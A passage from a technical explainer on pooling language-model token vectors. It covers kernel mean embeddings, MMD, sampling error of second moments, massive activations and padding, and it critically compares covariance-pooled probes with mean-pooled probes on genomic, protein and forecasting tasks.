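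A kernel can omit most of the waves and still distinguish finite texts. Muandet and colleagues give the example of the sinc kernel, which ignores all waves above a certain frequency. It fails to separate some pairs of distributions, but it separates any two different distributions over a bounded range, because their characteristic functions are so smooth that the values at low frequencies determine those at high ones.

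The MMD of a characteristic kernel also measures how close two distributions are. *Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf, 2016) shows that if all tokens lie in a closed, bounded region and the kernel is continuous and characteristic, the MMD goes to zero exactly when the average of every continuous function converges to its average under the target distribution.

### Two sets of four numbers

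The sets {0, 3, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 7} have the same mean and second moment but different third moments. This table shows the average kernel value for each kind of pair.

| Kernel | Within the first set | Within the second set | Between the sets | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + xy)² | 331.75 | 331.75 | 331.75 | 0 |
| (1 + xy)³ | 9,420.5 | 11,772.5 | 10,524.5 | 144 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.34551 | 0.34551 | 0.22415 | 0.24272 |

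The quadratic kernel cannot distinguish the sets. The cubic kernel gives 144, the square of the difference between the average cubes, 92 and 104. The cubic and Gaussian kernels use different scales, so the cubic kernel's larger value does not mean it detects the difference more easily.

The Gaussian result also depends on the bandwidth.

| Bandwidth σ | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.243 |
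| 3 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

At σ = 0.1, each number is similar only to itself, so the squared MMD is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Any two sets of four numbers would give the same value if all eight numbers were far enough apart, so it shows that the sets differ but not by how much.

At large bandwidths, the squared MMD is close to 60/σ⁶. Expanding the Gaussian kernel in powers of 1/σ² shows why it falls so quickly. If two distributions first differ in their means, the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². If they first differ in the second moment, it shrinks as 1/σ⁴, and if they first differ in the third, as 1/σ⁶. A wide Gaussian kernel still includes every moment but gives the higher ones very little weight.

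### Random features as pooling

Comparing two texts of 1,000 tokens each takes about two million kernel values. Rahimi and Recht proposed a cheaper approximation in 2007. It draws r random vectors w_j from the same distribution as before and r random shifts b_j between 0 and 2π, then gives each token the features

√(2/r) cos(w_j·x + b_j).

To see why this works, note that

2 cos(w·x + b) cos(w·y + b) = cos(w·(x − y)) + cos(w·(x + y) + 2b).

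The first term averages to the Gaussian kernel, and the second averages to zero over the random shift b. The dot product of two tokens' random features is therefore close to k(x, y) when r is large.

The embedding is now a list of r numbers, each the average over tokens of cos(w_j·x_t + b_j), multiplied by a constant. This is mean pooling after a fixed, random neural network layer with a cosine activation. The squared distance between two embeddings approximates the squared MMD, and each text needs to go through the layer only once.

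Even one cosine can distinguish the two sets of numbers. With w = 1 and b = 0, the average is 0.31 for {0, 3, 5, 6} and 0.06 for {1, 2, 4, 7}. The cosine is analytic and not a polynomial, so it meets the conditions of the theorem by Amir and colleagues on how many random features identify a text.

*Feature Selection for Discovering Distributional Treatment Effect Modifiers* (Chikahara, Yamada and Kashima, 2022) uses weighted averages of such cosines to find which people respond differently to a treatment. The method can detect a treatment that raises half of the outcomes by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, even though its average effect is zero. Calculating the measure directly from pairs takes on the order of n³ steps for n people, so the paper approximates the kernel.

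### What the bandwidth does in high dimension

Suppose the token vectors have 4,096 independent normal coordinates with variance 1. The squared distance between two tokens is then about 8,192, with a standard deviation of only 181.

With σ = 1, the kernel value for two different tokens is about exp(−4,096), which a computer rounds to zero. The squared MMD between texts of T and S tokens is then 1/T + 1/S, whatever the texts contain.

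A common remedy is the median heuristic, which sets σ² to the median squared distance between tokens. Here that is about 8,192, so nearly every pair of different tokens has a kernel value between 0.59 and 0.62. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is almost a linear function of the squared distance,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y.

The terms ‖x‖² and ‖y‖² cancel in the MMD formula and leave a multiple of the linear kernel x·y. Apart from the contribution of pairs that match a token with itself, the MMD then mostly measures the distance between means, even though the kernel is characteristic.

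A difference in covariance can have too small an effect on the MMD to detect in practice. Suppose one text's tokens come from the distribution just described, and the other's come from the same distribution except that the first two coordinates have a covariance of 0.5. With the median bandwidth, the squared MMD between these distributions is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. Estimating it from 1,000 independent tokens per text gives a standard error of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 6,000 times as large.

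The difference is easy to detect from the same tokens if one knows which coordinates to check. The average product of the first two coordinates differs by 0.5 between the texts, with a standard error of about 0.05. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact errors would differ, but the Gaussian kernel's disadvantage comes from spreading its sensitivity over all 4,096 coordinates.

Muandet and colleagues cite experiments and theory in which MMD tests lose power as the dimension grows. They also report that the error of the MMD estimate falls as 1/√n for n samples, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. Tests can still lose power because the true distance can shrink much faster than the error does.

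One can instead choose the kernel that gives the test the most power, or reduce the tokens to a few relevant directions first. Muandet and colleagues consider how to choose a good kernel an open question.

### Learning from embedded distributions

A linear probe on Φ_X averages one function, w·φ(x_t), over the tokens. With a Gaussian kernel, this function can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, whereas a linear probe on M can only average a quadratic polynomial.

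The support measure machine, which Muandet and others proposed in 2012, trains such a classifier without calculating the features. It adapts the support vector machine, a standard classifier for single points, to whole distributions. Its score for a new text X is

Σ_i α_i K(X_i, X),

where X_i are the training texts, α_i are learned weights, and K is the average of k over all pairs with one token from each text. For 1,000 training texts of 500 tokens each, calculating K for every pair of texts takes about 125 billion kernel values. Random features avoid this by reducing each text to r numbers.

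Even if an embedding captures the whole distribution, a linear probe can't read every property from it. For example, a linear probe still can't reliably detect texts that contain both negations and praise, because the embedding of a mixture is a weighted average of the embeddings of its parts, just as with the mean.

The solution is a second kernel that compares the embeddings themselves. Kachaiev and Recanatesi (2024), in *Learning to Embed Distributions via Maximum Kernel Entropy*, describe the standard choice,

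exp(−(λ/2)‖Φ_X − Φ_Y‖²),

where λ sets how quickly the similarity between two texts falls with distance. If the first kernel is characteristic and all tokens lie in a closed, bounded region, classifiers built from this second kernel can approximate any continuous function of the distribution. This includes functions that multiply two averages.

They also train an encoder that maps the tokens into a more suitable space before the first kernel compares them. This training uses no labels and pulls each distribution's tokens together while spreading different distributions apart. They then train a separate classifier on the resulting kernel.

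Distribution regression means predicting a number or label from a distribution. Kachaiev and Recanatesi give the example of predicting a patient's health from several blood measurements. The data have two sources of sampling error, because we see only some patients and only some measurements of each. An error bound that Muandet and colleagues cite goes to zero if the number of patients grows and the number of measurements per patient grows faster than the logarithm of the number of patients. So a moderate number of measurements per patient can be enough, although the bound assumes that the measurements are independent.

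For a text, the second kind of error arises only if the text stands for something larger, such as all of its author's writing.

### Kernels on word and token vectors

In *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019), Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues compared sentences without pooling their word vectors. They treated the 300 coordinates of a word vector as 300 observations and used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two tables of kernel values are. They reported strong results on standard tests of sentence similarity.

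With a linear kernel, CKA is closely related to second moments. If the rows of X are a sentence's word vectors, the sentence's table is X'X, which contains the dot product of every pair of coordinates over the words. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two sentences' second moments, computed after subtracting from each word vector the average of its own 300 coordinates. For two single words, it is the squared cosine between their centered vectors.

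*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two language models by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with a Gaussian kernel, between the token vectors of their responses to the same prompt. Averaged over prompts, these distances ranked the 496 pairs among 32 models in nearly the same order as distances between whole-response embeddings did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Both methods also found the same nearest neighbour for 28 of the models.

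The full token distribution therefore added little to this comparison of models. It could still reveal differences between individual responses that averaging over prompts hides. The agreement could also be because a wide Gaussian kernel mostly compares means.

A related problem is comparing whole collections of texts. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which generate a text by gradually refining many tokens at once, to reduce the MMD between generated and real texts. It compares two texts by averaging a Gaussian kernel over all pairs of their tokens.

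The terms that compare generated texts with each other are essential because they keep the generated texts from becoming alike. Without them, training only rewards each generated text for resembling real ones. When the researchers used only the comparison between real and generated texts, models that use continuous vectors quickly collapsed, and models that use discrete tokens performed worse.

The paper acknowledges that even a perfect match would not guarantee that the model generates the right texts. Suppose half the texts in one collection contain only the token a and the other half only b, while every text in a second collection contains both equally. If each token has a fixed vector, averaging the token kernel gives an MMD of zero between the collections, because both contain equal shares of a and b overall. Contextual vectors might differ between the collections, but the kernel alone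 does not capture which tokens came from the same text.

*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion language models that work with continuous vectors, avoids this by comparing texts with a Gaussian kernel. It scores each text's tokens along 128 random directions and records, for each direction, the fraction of scores below every possible threshold. It also includes the last token's vector, which can reflect word order because the encoder computes it from the whole text. Texts that contain only a or only b then differ from mixed texts before averaging over the collection, so the MMD can detect the difference.

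## How can a second moment be estimated from one sequence?

The second moment of one text's tokens is M = X'X/T, which is exact apart from rounding. Estimation matters only if the text is treated as a sample from a larger source, such as its author's writing in general. The source has its own mean m and covariance Σ_0, and the text's μ, M and Σ differ from the source's values by chance.

### How large is the error?

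For independent tokens, the expected squared error of the mean is

expected ‖μ − m‖² = tr Σ_0 / T,

so the typical error is √(tr Σ_0 / T). In practice, one has to replace tr Σ_0 with the text's own tr Σ. For 1,000 tokens of width 4,096 with variance 1 in every coordinate, the typical error is 2.02, although each coordinate is off by only about 0.03.

For the second moment, suppose the tokens are also normally distributed with mean zero. The source's second moment is then Σ_0, and

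expected ‖M − Σ_0‖² = ((tr Σ_0)² + tr(Σ_0²)) / T.

Dividing by ‖Σ_0‖², which equals tr(Σ_0²), gives a relative error of about

√((r + 1)/T), where r = (tr Σ_0)² / tr(Σ_0²).

The number r is another effective rank, and it never exceeds the entropy-based version. If the tokens vary equally in all 4,096 directions, the relative error for 1,000 tokens is 2.02, so a matrix of zeros would be a better estimate than M. If r is 20, the error is 0.14. The accuracy of M therefore depends much more on how many directions the tokens vary in than on the width of the model.

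The eigenvalues can be especially misleading. The covariance of 1,000 tokens has at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues, so it shows no variance in at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions, even if the source varies equally in all of them. The nonzero eigenvalues are then too large. If every true eigenvalue is 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random covariance matrices, puts them between about 1.0 and 9.1.

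Single entries are much easier to estimate than the whole matrix. For two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the error of M_ij is about 0.03. A probe that needs only a few entries can work well even when the estimate of the full matrix is poor.

### Neighbouring tokens

Real tokens are not independent, because nearby words tend to share a subject and attention mixes information between them. The effective sample size is the number of independent tokens that would give the same error. If the correlation between a feature's scores falls as a^k with the distance k between tokens, the effective sample size for the mean is about

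T(1 − a)/(1 + a).

If scores k tokens apart have correlation a^k with a = 0.9, the average score over 1,000 tokens has an effective sample size of only 53. For normal scores with mean zero, the squares have correlation a^(2k), which falls faster with distance, so the average square has an effective sample size of 105.

A property that stays the same throughout a text, such as its topic, limits the effective sample size no matter how long the text is. If 10% of a feature's variance comes from the topic, the effective sample size for the mean cannot exceed 10. Learning about the author's other writing then requires more texts.

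Dependence also makes Σ too small on average. M is correct on average as long as each token, taken alone, follows the source's distribution. But Σ subtracts the text's own mean, which varies with the topic. With an effective sample size of n, the average of Σ is about Σ_0(1 − 1/n), or about 10% too small when n is 10.

One way to estimate these errors is to resample long blocks of text instead of single tokens. Sarfati and colleagues similarly resample whole questions to calculate confidence intervals for their forecasting probes, because their data contain several answers to each question. But block resampling cannot measure the error from a topic that covers the entire text, because every block has the same topic.

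### Tokens with enormous vectors

One irrelevant token can dominate even an exact second moment. Many language models have massive activations, which *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They typically occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often including the first.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a largest value of 17,536 in a standard model run on 512-token blocks of Wikipedia text, in the first token at layer 8. In a version with gated attention, which can scale down the output of attention, the largest value was 378. This table shows how much one such value adds to the average power of its coordinate over 512 tokens. If all the other tokens had a value of 1 in that coordinate, they would together add about 1 in every row.

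| Power | One value of 17,536 | One value of 378 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 600,608 | 279 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 105,000 |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 4.0 × 10^7 |

Such a token often has nearly the same vector in every text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in a model where tokens attend only to earlier ones, a fixed first token has no context that could change its vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the vector was also highly consistent across inputs in Qwen3-4B, which does not add a start marker.

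If this vector is z, it adds zz'/T to the second moment. This term is constant across texts of the same length, so a linear probe can cancel it. Across texts of different lengths, it mainly reflects the length T. In the standard model above, going from 512 to 513 tokens would lower the largest entry by about 1,171, far more than a typical feature could change it.

The problem depends on the layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer and disappear near the end of the model. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in layer 7 of 36, and the last two layers cancel them. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first in a sequence. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a sequence, so the number of affected tokens can vary.

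Dropping the first token is not always enough. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the token with the largest activations is not always the first, and that it changes from layer to layer more often in models that mix standard and linear attention. It is safer to measure the length of every token vector and look for outliers. This check may be unnecessary for some encoders, since *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found extremely long token vectors in Llama-like models but not in BERT-like ones.

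Attention patterns can't reliably replace this check. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), gating halved the largest values and another design cut them by 60%, but neither clearly reduced attention to the first token. Massive activations also seem avoidable. When Sun and colleagues changed how a seven-billion-parameter model normalizes its vectors, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 92 without making the model worse at predicting text.

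To keep every token, one can scale all the token vectors to the same length before pooling. At length √d, no coordinate can exceed 64 in a model of width 4,096, and every token contributes equally to the trace of M. However, the scaling also discards any information in the lengths of ordinary token vectors.

Some coordinates are extreme in most tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) calls these outlier dimensions and finds that in many models they favour the prediction of frequent words. Removing tokens does not help here, but one can standardize each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over the whole training set. Standardizing each text separately would set every mean to 0 and every variance to 1, erasing the information in μ and the diagonal of Σ.

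### Padding

The padding that brings short texts up to a common length can cause two separate errors.

The first occurs if the model attends to the padding, which changes the vectors of the real tokens. This can happen when a programmer forgets to supply the attention mask, which marks the tokens to ignore. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and made ten models treat them as real input. The vectors changed most in Llama 2 and two small Qwen models, and much less in the Gemma models.

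The second error occurs if the padding enters the average. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the software adds 900 zero vectors. Dividing by 1,000 makes both μ and M ten times too small, and the calculated covariance becomes

0.1M − 0.01μμ' = 0.1Σ + 0.09μμ'.

So even if all the real tokens are identical and Σ is zero, the result shows spread. Leaving out the padding and dividing by the number of real tokens fixes this. The same fix applies to markers with no content of interest. For example, ching-goodfire's *MAPS*, a probe for harmful protein mutations, drops the start and end markers and keeps only the amino acid vectors.

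### The compressed second moment

Goodfire reduces the size of M with two learned matrices, L and R, each with d rows and k columns:

M_k = (XL)'(XR)/T.

Each row of XL contains k scores for one token, and the same row of XR contains another k. Entry (a, b) of M_k is the average of (l_a·x_t)(r_b·x_t) over the tokens, where l_a is column a of L and r_b is column b of R. In the RNA example, a single entry would be enough if l_a detected the motif and r_b detected the loop.

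With k = 64, M_k has 4,096 entries, as many as the mean token vector in a model of width 4,096. Since M_k = L'MR, it contains only information already in M, but calculating it doesn't require building M. For 1,000 tokens, calculating M_k this way takes about 530 million multiplications, compared with about 17 billion to build M.

A linear probe with weights W on M_k gives

⟨W, L'MR⟩ = ⟨LWR', M⟩.

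It is therefore a linear probe on the full second moment, with a weight matrix of rank at most k. Each output can still combine up to 64 products of learned features.

Compression can also reduce sampling error. If L = R and the 64 learned features are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance, the relative error for 1,000 tokens is about 25%, compared with 202% in the earlier example with 4,096 directions. A massive activation has its largest effect on M in the rows and columns of a few coordinates, but compression can spread that effect to every entry of M_k, because each learned feature may give those coordinates some weight.

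### Training the projections

Supervised training fits L and R together with the probe, so they can capture combinations that predict the labels, even rare ones. This requires enough labels. At d = 4,096 and k = 64, L and R have 524,288 parameters, but the human genome has only about 20,000 genes to train on.

Massive activations can also interfere with this training. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to M_k. The derivative with respect to L is then MRG'. If one long token vector dominates M, nearly every update to L points along that vector, even if the best L would ignore it.

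Reconstruction training, which needs no labels, minimizes

‖L M_k R' − M‖.

For a single text, one best solution sets L = R, with the k eigenvectors of M that have the largest eigenvalues as columns. This is principal component analysis without subtracting the mean. But the same L and R have to work for all texts, so training favours directions that are large in many of them.

Directions with large eigenvalues are not always the useful ones. Leaving out a direction with eigenvalue 100 adds 10,000 to a text's squared error, while leaving out one with eigenvalue 1 adds only 1, so a rare motif could disappear even if it determines the label. Goodfire also allows a mixture of the two kinds of training, which could help when labels are scarce.

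Goodfire reports that subtracting the mean did not help, but gives no figures. Subtracting it takes little extra computation, because the centred version is just M_k − (L'μ)(R'μ)'. Keeping the mean makes sense for Goodfire's probe of genetic variants, because that probe pools differences, and zero means that the mutation changed nothing. Subtracting the mean would remove any change shared by all positions.

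### Older ways to simplify the second moment

The simplest alternative keeps only the d variances on the diagonal of Σ. It needs no training but loses every product of two different coordinates, so it cannot distinguish the earlier sequences A, with tokens (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B, with tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing other directions first can fix this, because

(u·x)(v·x) = (((u + v)·x)² − ((u − v)·x)²) / 4.

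The average squares of the token vectors' components along u + v and u − v give the average product of their components along u and v, but one has to know or learn which directions to use.

Compact bilinear pooling, a method from image recognition, uses random directions instead. One version draws D pairs of random vectors s_j and r_j, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and stores the D numbers s_j'Mr_j. The dot product of two texts' lists, divided by D, approximates the inner product of their second moments. This works because (s·x)(s·y) averages to x·y over random s, so the product (s·x)(s·y)(r·x)(r·y) averages to (x·y)², the quadratic kernel.

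With normal random vectors and D = 4,096, the estimate of M's squared norm has a relative error of 2% to 4%. The method is less precise about particular features. For vectors u and v of length 1, an estimate of u'Mv from the list has an error of at least about ‖M‖/√D. If ‖M‖ is 100, the error is at least about 1.6, which is too large to detect the difference of 0.03 in the RNA example.

Shrinkage addresses sampling error instead of size. It replaces Σ with

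(1 − a)Σ + a(tr Σ/d)I,

where a is between 0 and 1. This pulls the eigenvalues toward their average and makes the zero ones positive, at the cost of making all texts look more alike. If a is the same for every text, shrinkage does not let a linear probe compute anything new, because the probe can get the same score from Σ with different weights. Shrinkage is more useful before a nonlinear step such as inverting the matrix, or if a is larger for shorter texts. Standard rules for choosing a assume independent observations, so they may shrink too little when neighbouring tokens are similar.

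The matrix square root, also common in image recognition, replaces each eigenvalue of M with its square root, so a ratio of a million between two eigenvalues becomes a ratio of 1,000. This reduces the influence of a massive activation but does not remove it, and gives more weight to small eigenvalues that may be mostly noise. A linear probe on the result no longer averages a fixed score over the tokens, so the simple heatmap of token scores is no longer available.

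Some recent probes combine the square root with learned compression. *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compresses differences between DNA sequences from 768 to 64 dimensions, adds to the diagonal of the compressed matrix, and then takes its square root to reduce the effect of dominant eigenvalues. Taking the square root is safest when L = R, because otherwise the compressed matrix need not be symmetric and may have no real square root.

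Both this probe and MAPS use Newton–Schulz iterations, which approximate the square root with matrix multiplications. For a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, the method acts on each eigenvalue λ separately, starting with y = λ and z = 1. Every iteration multiplies both y and z by (3 − yz)/2, and y approaches √λ. MAPS uses only three iterations, which turn 0.25 into 0.49, close to the true root of 0.5, but turn 0.01 into 0.033 instead of 0.1. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, three iterations reduce the ratio from 100 to about 30, while an exact square root would reduce it to 10.

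## Do probes on second moments beat probes on the mean?

In the few published comparisons, probes on second moments have usually beaten probes on the mean. The largest gains are on DNA and protein models, and the evidence for language models is much weaker. Goodfire or teams that include its researchers produced all of these results, and they do not report matching the sizes of the two probes in any of the comparisons.

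Most of the comparisons use AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task | Model | Measure | Mean | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signal of 39 genomic tracks | NTv3 | R² | baseline | 52.9% higher |
| 763 Gene Ontology terms | NTv3 | AUROC | baseline | 8.4% higher |
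| Harmful protein variants | ESM-C | AUROC | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| Correct forecasts | GLM-4.7-Flash | AUROC | 0.768 | 0.790 |

### Earlier methods

Second-order pooling is older than these probes. Snyder and colleagues introduced x-vectors for speaker recognition in 2018. Their network computes a vector for each short slice of a recording, then takes the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate across the slices. The standard deviations use only the diagonal of Σ.

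In the same year, Torki represented a document by the covariance of its fixed word vectors, which also includes products of different coordinates. SoT, a 2021 method for transformers, combines a second-order summary of the ordinary tokens with the special token that classifiers usually use.

X-vectors and SoT train the network together with the pooling, so the network can learn vectors that suit a second-order summary. A probe has to use the vectors as they are, so second-order pooling may not help probes even if it helps these methods.

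### Genes and genomic tracks

Goodfire first tested covariance pooling on NTv3, a DNA model. In one experiment, the task was to predict the mean signal of 39 genomic tracks, which are measurements along the DNA, such as how accessible it is to proteins. R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was 52.9% higher with covariance pooling than with mean pooling. The gain is relative, so it could be an increase from 0.20 to 0.31 or from 0.60 to 0.92.

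The mean's much worse performance on this task is surprising because the target is itself an average. If each token vector contained a track's signal as a linear feature, a linear probe on the mean could predict the average signal exactly. The covariance probe's gain therefore suggests that the signal depends on products of features within a token. But that probe also had learned projections, which may have helped for other reasons.

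In the other experiment, classifiers predicted 763 Gene Ontology terms, which are standard labels for what genes do. Here Goodfire learned the compression by reconstruction, without using the labels, and froze it before training the classifiers. The AUC was 8.4% higher than with mean pooling. If that is also a relative gain, an AUC of 0.70 would rise to 0.76.

The Gene Ontology result is better evidence for the second moment itself, because the projections could not adapt to the labels. But the compressed matrix may have given the classifiers more numbers than the mean did. Goodfire calls both tests "small-scale experiments to sanity-check the approach" and does not report how much the results varied between training runs.

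### Harmful protein variants

The clearest comparison is in *MAPS*, ching-goodfire's probe for harmful protein mutations. On 9,841 variants from 60 genes, covariance pooling of ESM-C vectors reached an AUROC of 0.9326, compared with 0.8820 for mean pooling of the same vectors. Covariance pooling also beat mean pooling on vectors from Evo 2, a DNA model.

The cross-validation never put variants of the same gene in both the training and test data. Otherwise, a probe could score well just by identifying the gene, because some genes have a much larger share of harmful variants than others.

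Random differences between training runs probably don't explain a gap of 0.05. In six later runs of the covariance probe, with two random seeds and three training sets, the AUROC on a larger test set ranged only from 0.9442 to 0.9463.

The choice of genes adds more uncertainty. The larger test set had 581 proteins, and resampling groups of related proteins gave 95% intervals about 0.017 wide. Resampling individual variants gave intervals less than half as wide, because it ignored the similarity between variants of the same protein. If interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of proteins, a test on 60 genes would have an interval about 0.05 wide. The difference between the two probes' scores should be more precise than either score, since both probes used the same variants, but ching-goodfire gives no interval for it.

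Nobody can recheck this comparison because its data no longer exist. On a second page about MAPS, ching-goodfire points out that none of the published probes is mean-pooled, so they provide no evidence for choosing covariance pooling. But the public data include the mean difference vector for each of 200,913 variants, so anyone could train a mean-pooled probe.

A third probe could show how much of the gain comes from avoiding the cancellation of opposite changes. Its input would be the average squared change in each coordinate, which is 2,560 numbers, the same as for the mean. These squares do not directly record which coordinates change together, so if this probe matched the covariance probe, avoiding cancellation would be enough to explain the gain.

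### EVEE and a test on melons

*EVEE* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses a covariance probe on Evo 2 to predict which human genetic variants cause disease. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on about 833,000 single-letter changes from ClinVar, a public database of variants. Goodfire's post about the work gives the number of variants as 839,000. The probe also reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training data contained none.

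EVEE did better than existing tools, but those tools use different models and inputs, so the comparison does not show how much the pooling helped. Neither the preprint's abstract nor Goodfire's post compares the probe with mean pooling of the same Evo 2 vectors. EVEE's public dataset includes scores from tools such as AlphaMissense and CADD for 4.2 million variants, but its description mentions no mean-pooled baseline.

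The choice of layer can matter as much as the pooling. *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers* reports that for the DNA model NT-v2, a single number from a middle layer beat the 1,024-dimensional mean of the last layer by 0.049 AUROC. That is almost the same as the gain from covariance pooling in MAPS. In Evo 2, though, the mean was competitive with a feature based on the size of the change in the model's vectors. A fair comparison of pooling methods therefore has to use the same layer for both probes, as MAPS did, or choose the best layer for each using validation data.

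An independent attempt to reuse EVEE's method failed. Sun and colleagues trained its covariance probe on melon DNA to find variants near locations associated with fruit quality. An earlier analysis gave an AUROC of 0.748. When they put variants that tend to be inherited together either all in the training set or all in the test set, the AUROC fell to about 0.51, no better than guessing.

This is weak evidence against second moments. Every variant within 20,000 DNA letters of a known association was labeled positive, including many that probably have no effect. Sun and colleagues had no mean-pooled baseline on the same split, so a mean probe might have failed too. Their result does show how much a poor split can inflate a probe's score.

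### Forecasts by language models

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast would be correct. Their main model, EF-8B, reads a question and usually some news articles, writes its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability.

They trained mean, attention and covariance probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning, 252 of each kind. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21. Its AUROC was 0.756, about the same as the 0.758 for the model's own stated probabilities. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the fraction of correct answers, after grouping answers with similar predictions.

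These results support using a probe instead of the model's stated confidence, but they are weak evidence that covariance pooling is better than the mean. One problem is that the researchers justify their choice of probe with results on the test questions, then report its performance on the same questions. The best of many scores is likely to be partly due to luck. The mean and attention probes had as many chances to benefit from luck, so this does not automatically favour covariance, but it makes the size of any advantage unreliable.

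The test set also has only 302 questions, with ten answers to each, so its 3,020 answers amount to fewer independent examples. If each question counted as one independent example, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.756 would be about 0.03. Comparisons between probes on the same questions are more precise, but a small difference could still be due to chance, especially since the researchers trained the grid with only one random seed.

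The paper's main text says that covariance probes match attention probes at ranking forecasts, but its appendix calls covariance pooling the strongest of the three. Probes that used only tokens up to the end of the prompt already scored about 0.76, so also pooling over the reasoning added little or nothing to the chosen probe's score.

The probes differed more noticeably in calibration. Attention probes were consistently overconfident, while covariance probes were much better calibrated. This is weak evidence about what the second moment preserves, because dividing a probe's raw scores by a constant fitted on validation data can often correct overconfidence without changing how the scores rank. Sarfati and colleagues made no such correction, so the difference may come from how the probes responded to training.

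Text length could also have influenced the probe. EF-8B comes from Qwen3 8B, whose massive activations at layer 21 can make the second moment depend strongly on length. Length could help predict correctness if the model writes more about difficult questions. The same activations affect the mean, so a length effect would not necessarily favour covariance over the mean. Sarfati and colleagues report that reasoning length does not explain their results for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, but they give no such check for EF-8B.

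The experiments on GLM models have a better design, because the researchers used validation data to choose the layer and type of probe.

| Model | Probe | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean, main result | 28 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Covariance, best AUROC | 26 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention, main result | 18 | 0.783 |

Neither model's main result used covariance pooling. The 0.790 appears only in a note on the best AUROC, and it may be the highest of several test scores rather than the score of a probe chosen in advance.

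The GLM-4.7-Flash probes also differed in how long they could train. The mean probe could make up to 80 passes through the training data, while the covariance probe could make only three. Given their batch sizes, that is at most about 3,700 updates for the mean probe and 1,100 for the covariance probe. The shorter training may have hurt the covariance probe's performance or protected it from overfitting.

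In another experiment, on mathematics problems, the researchers used validation data to choose probes that read only the last token before the answer. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.929 on two versions of Qwen3 8B. Pooling may be unnecessary when a model has already gathered the relevant information in one token.

### Related tests without second moments

For text encoders, probes on second moments may improve only slightly on probes on the mean. Hara and colleagues found that in most fine-tuned encoders, averaging hides relatively little difference in spread between texts. They also note that mean-pooled encoders are competitive with methods that compare all the token vectors. But they did not test trained probes, which can use even small differences.

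*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared mean pooling with the last token in three language models. For detecting sentiment, mean pooling had a higher AUROC, by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these differences was significant after correcting for all 18 comparisons in the analysis. If averaging over the whole text adds so little on this task, a second moment may not add much either, though the study did not test one.

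For DNA, *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* compared probes on frozen vectors with models fine-tuned for each task. On promoters, the regions where the reading of a gene begins, the probes recovered 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned models' performance. On splice sites, where a cell cuts and joins RNA, they recovered only 60% to 88% on average, which suggests more room for improvement there.

Splice sites depend on exact local patterns, so averaging might hide them. The choice among six pooling methods made a substantial difference but did not explain the whole gap. None of the six used second moments, so it remains unknown whether second-moment pooling would do better.

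The study's design would suit such a test because it uses five random seeds and reports the best result in the whole grid separately from the result for settings chosen on validation data. The forecasting study does not separate the two in its main result.

### A fairer comparison

Covariance probes are usually much larger than mean probes. For a model of width 4,096, a one-output linear probe on the mean has 4,097 parameters. A covariance probe with a 64 by 64 compressed matrix has 528,385, nearly all of them in the projections L and R.

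A larger probe does not always do better on new data, because it can easily overfit when labels are scarce. This is one reason Goodfire considers mean pooling a strong baseline. In the forecasting study, an attention probe with one query has only about twice as many parameters as the mean probe, yet according to the main text, attention and covariance probes rank equally well.

Comparing a covariance probe to a linear probe on the mean has a more specific problem. The score of a linear probe on M includes the term μ'Wμ, which a linear probe on μ cannot compute. The probe on M could therefore outperform the probe on μ even if Σ contained no useful information, because it can multiply the averages of two features.

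One can test this without changing the number of parameters. The covariance probe reads L'MR, and a control probe would read

(L'μ)(R'μ)' = L'μμ'R

instead. Both probes have the same projections, the same number of inputs to the final layer and the same training procedure. The only difference between their inputs is L'ΣR. If they perform equally well, the gain over a linear mean probe came from multiplying averages. If the covariance probe does better, products within the same token contributed something that the mean could not provide.

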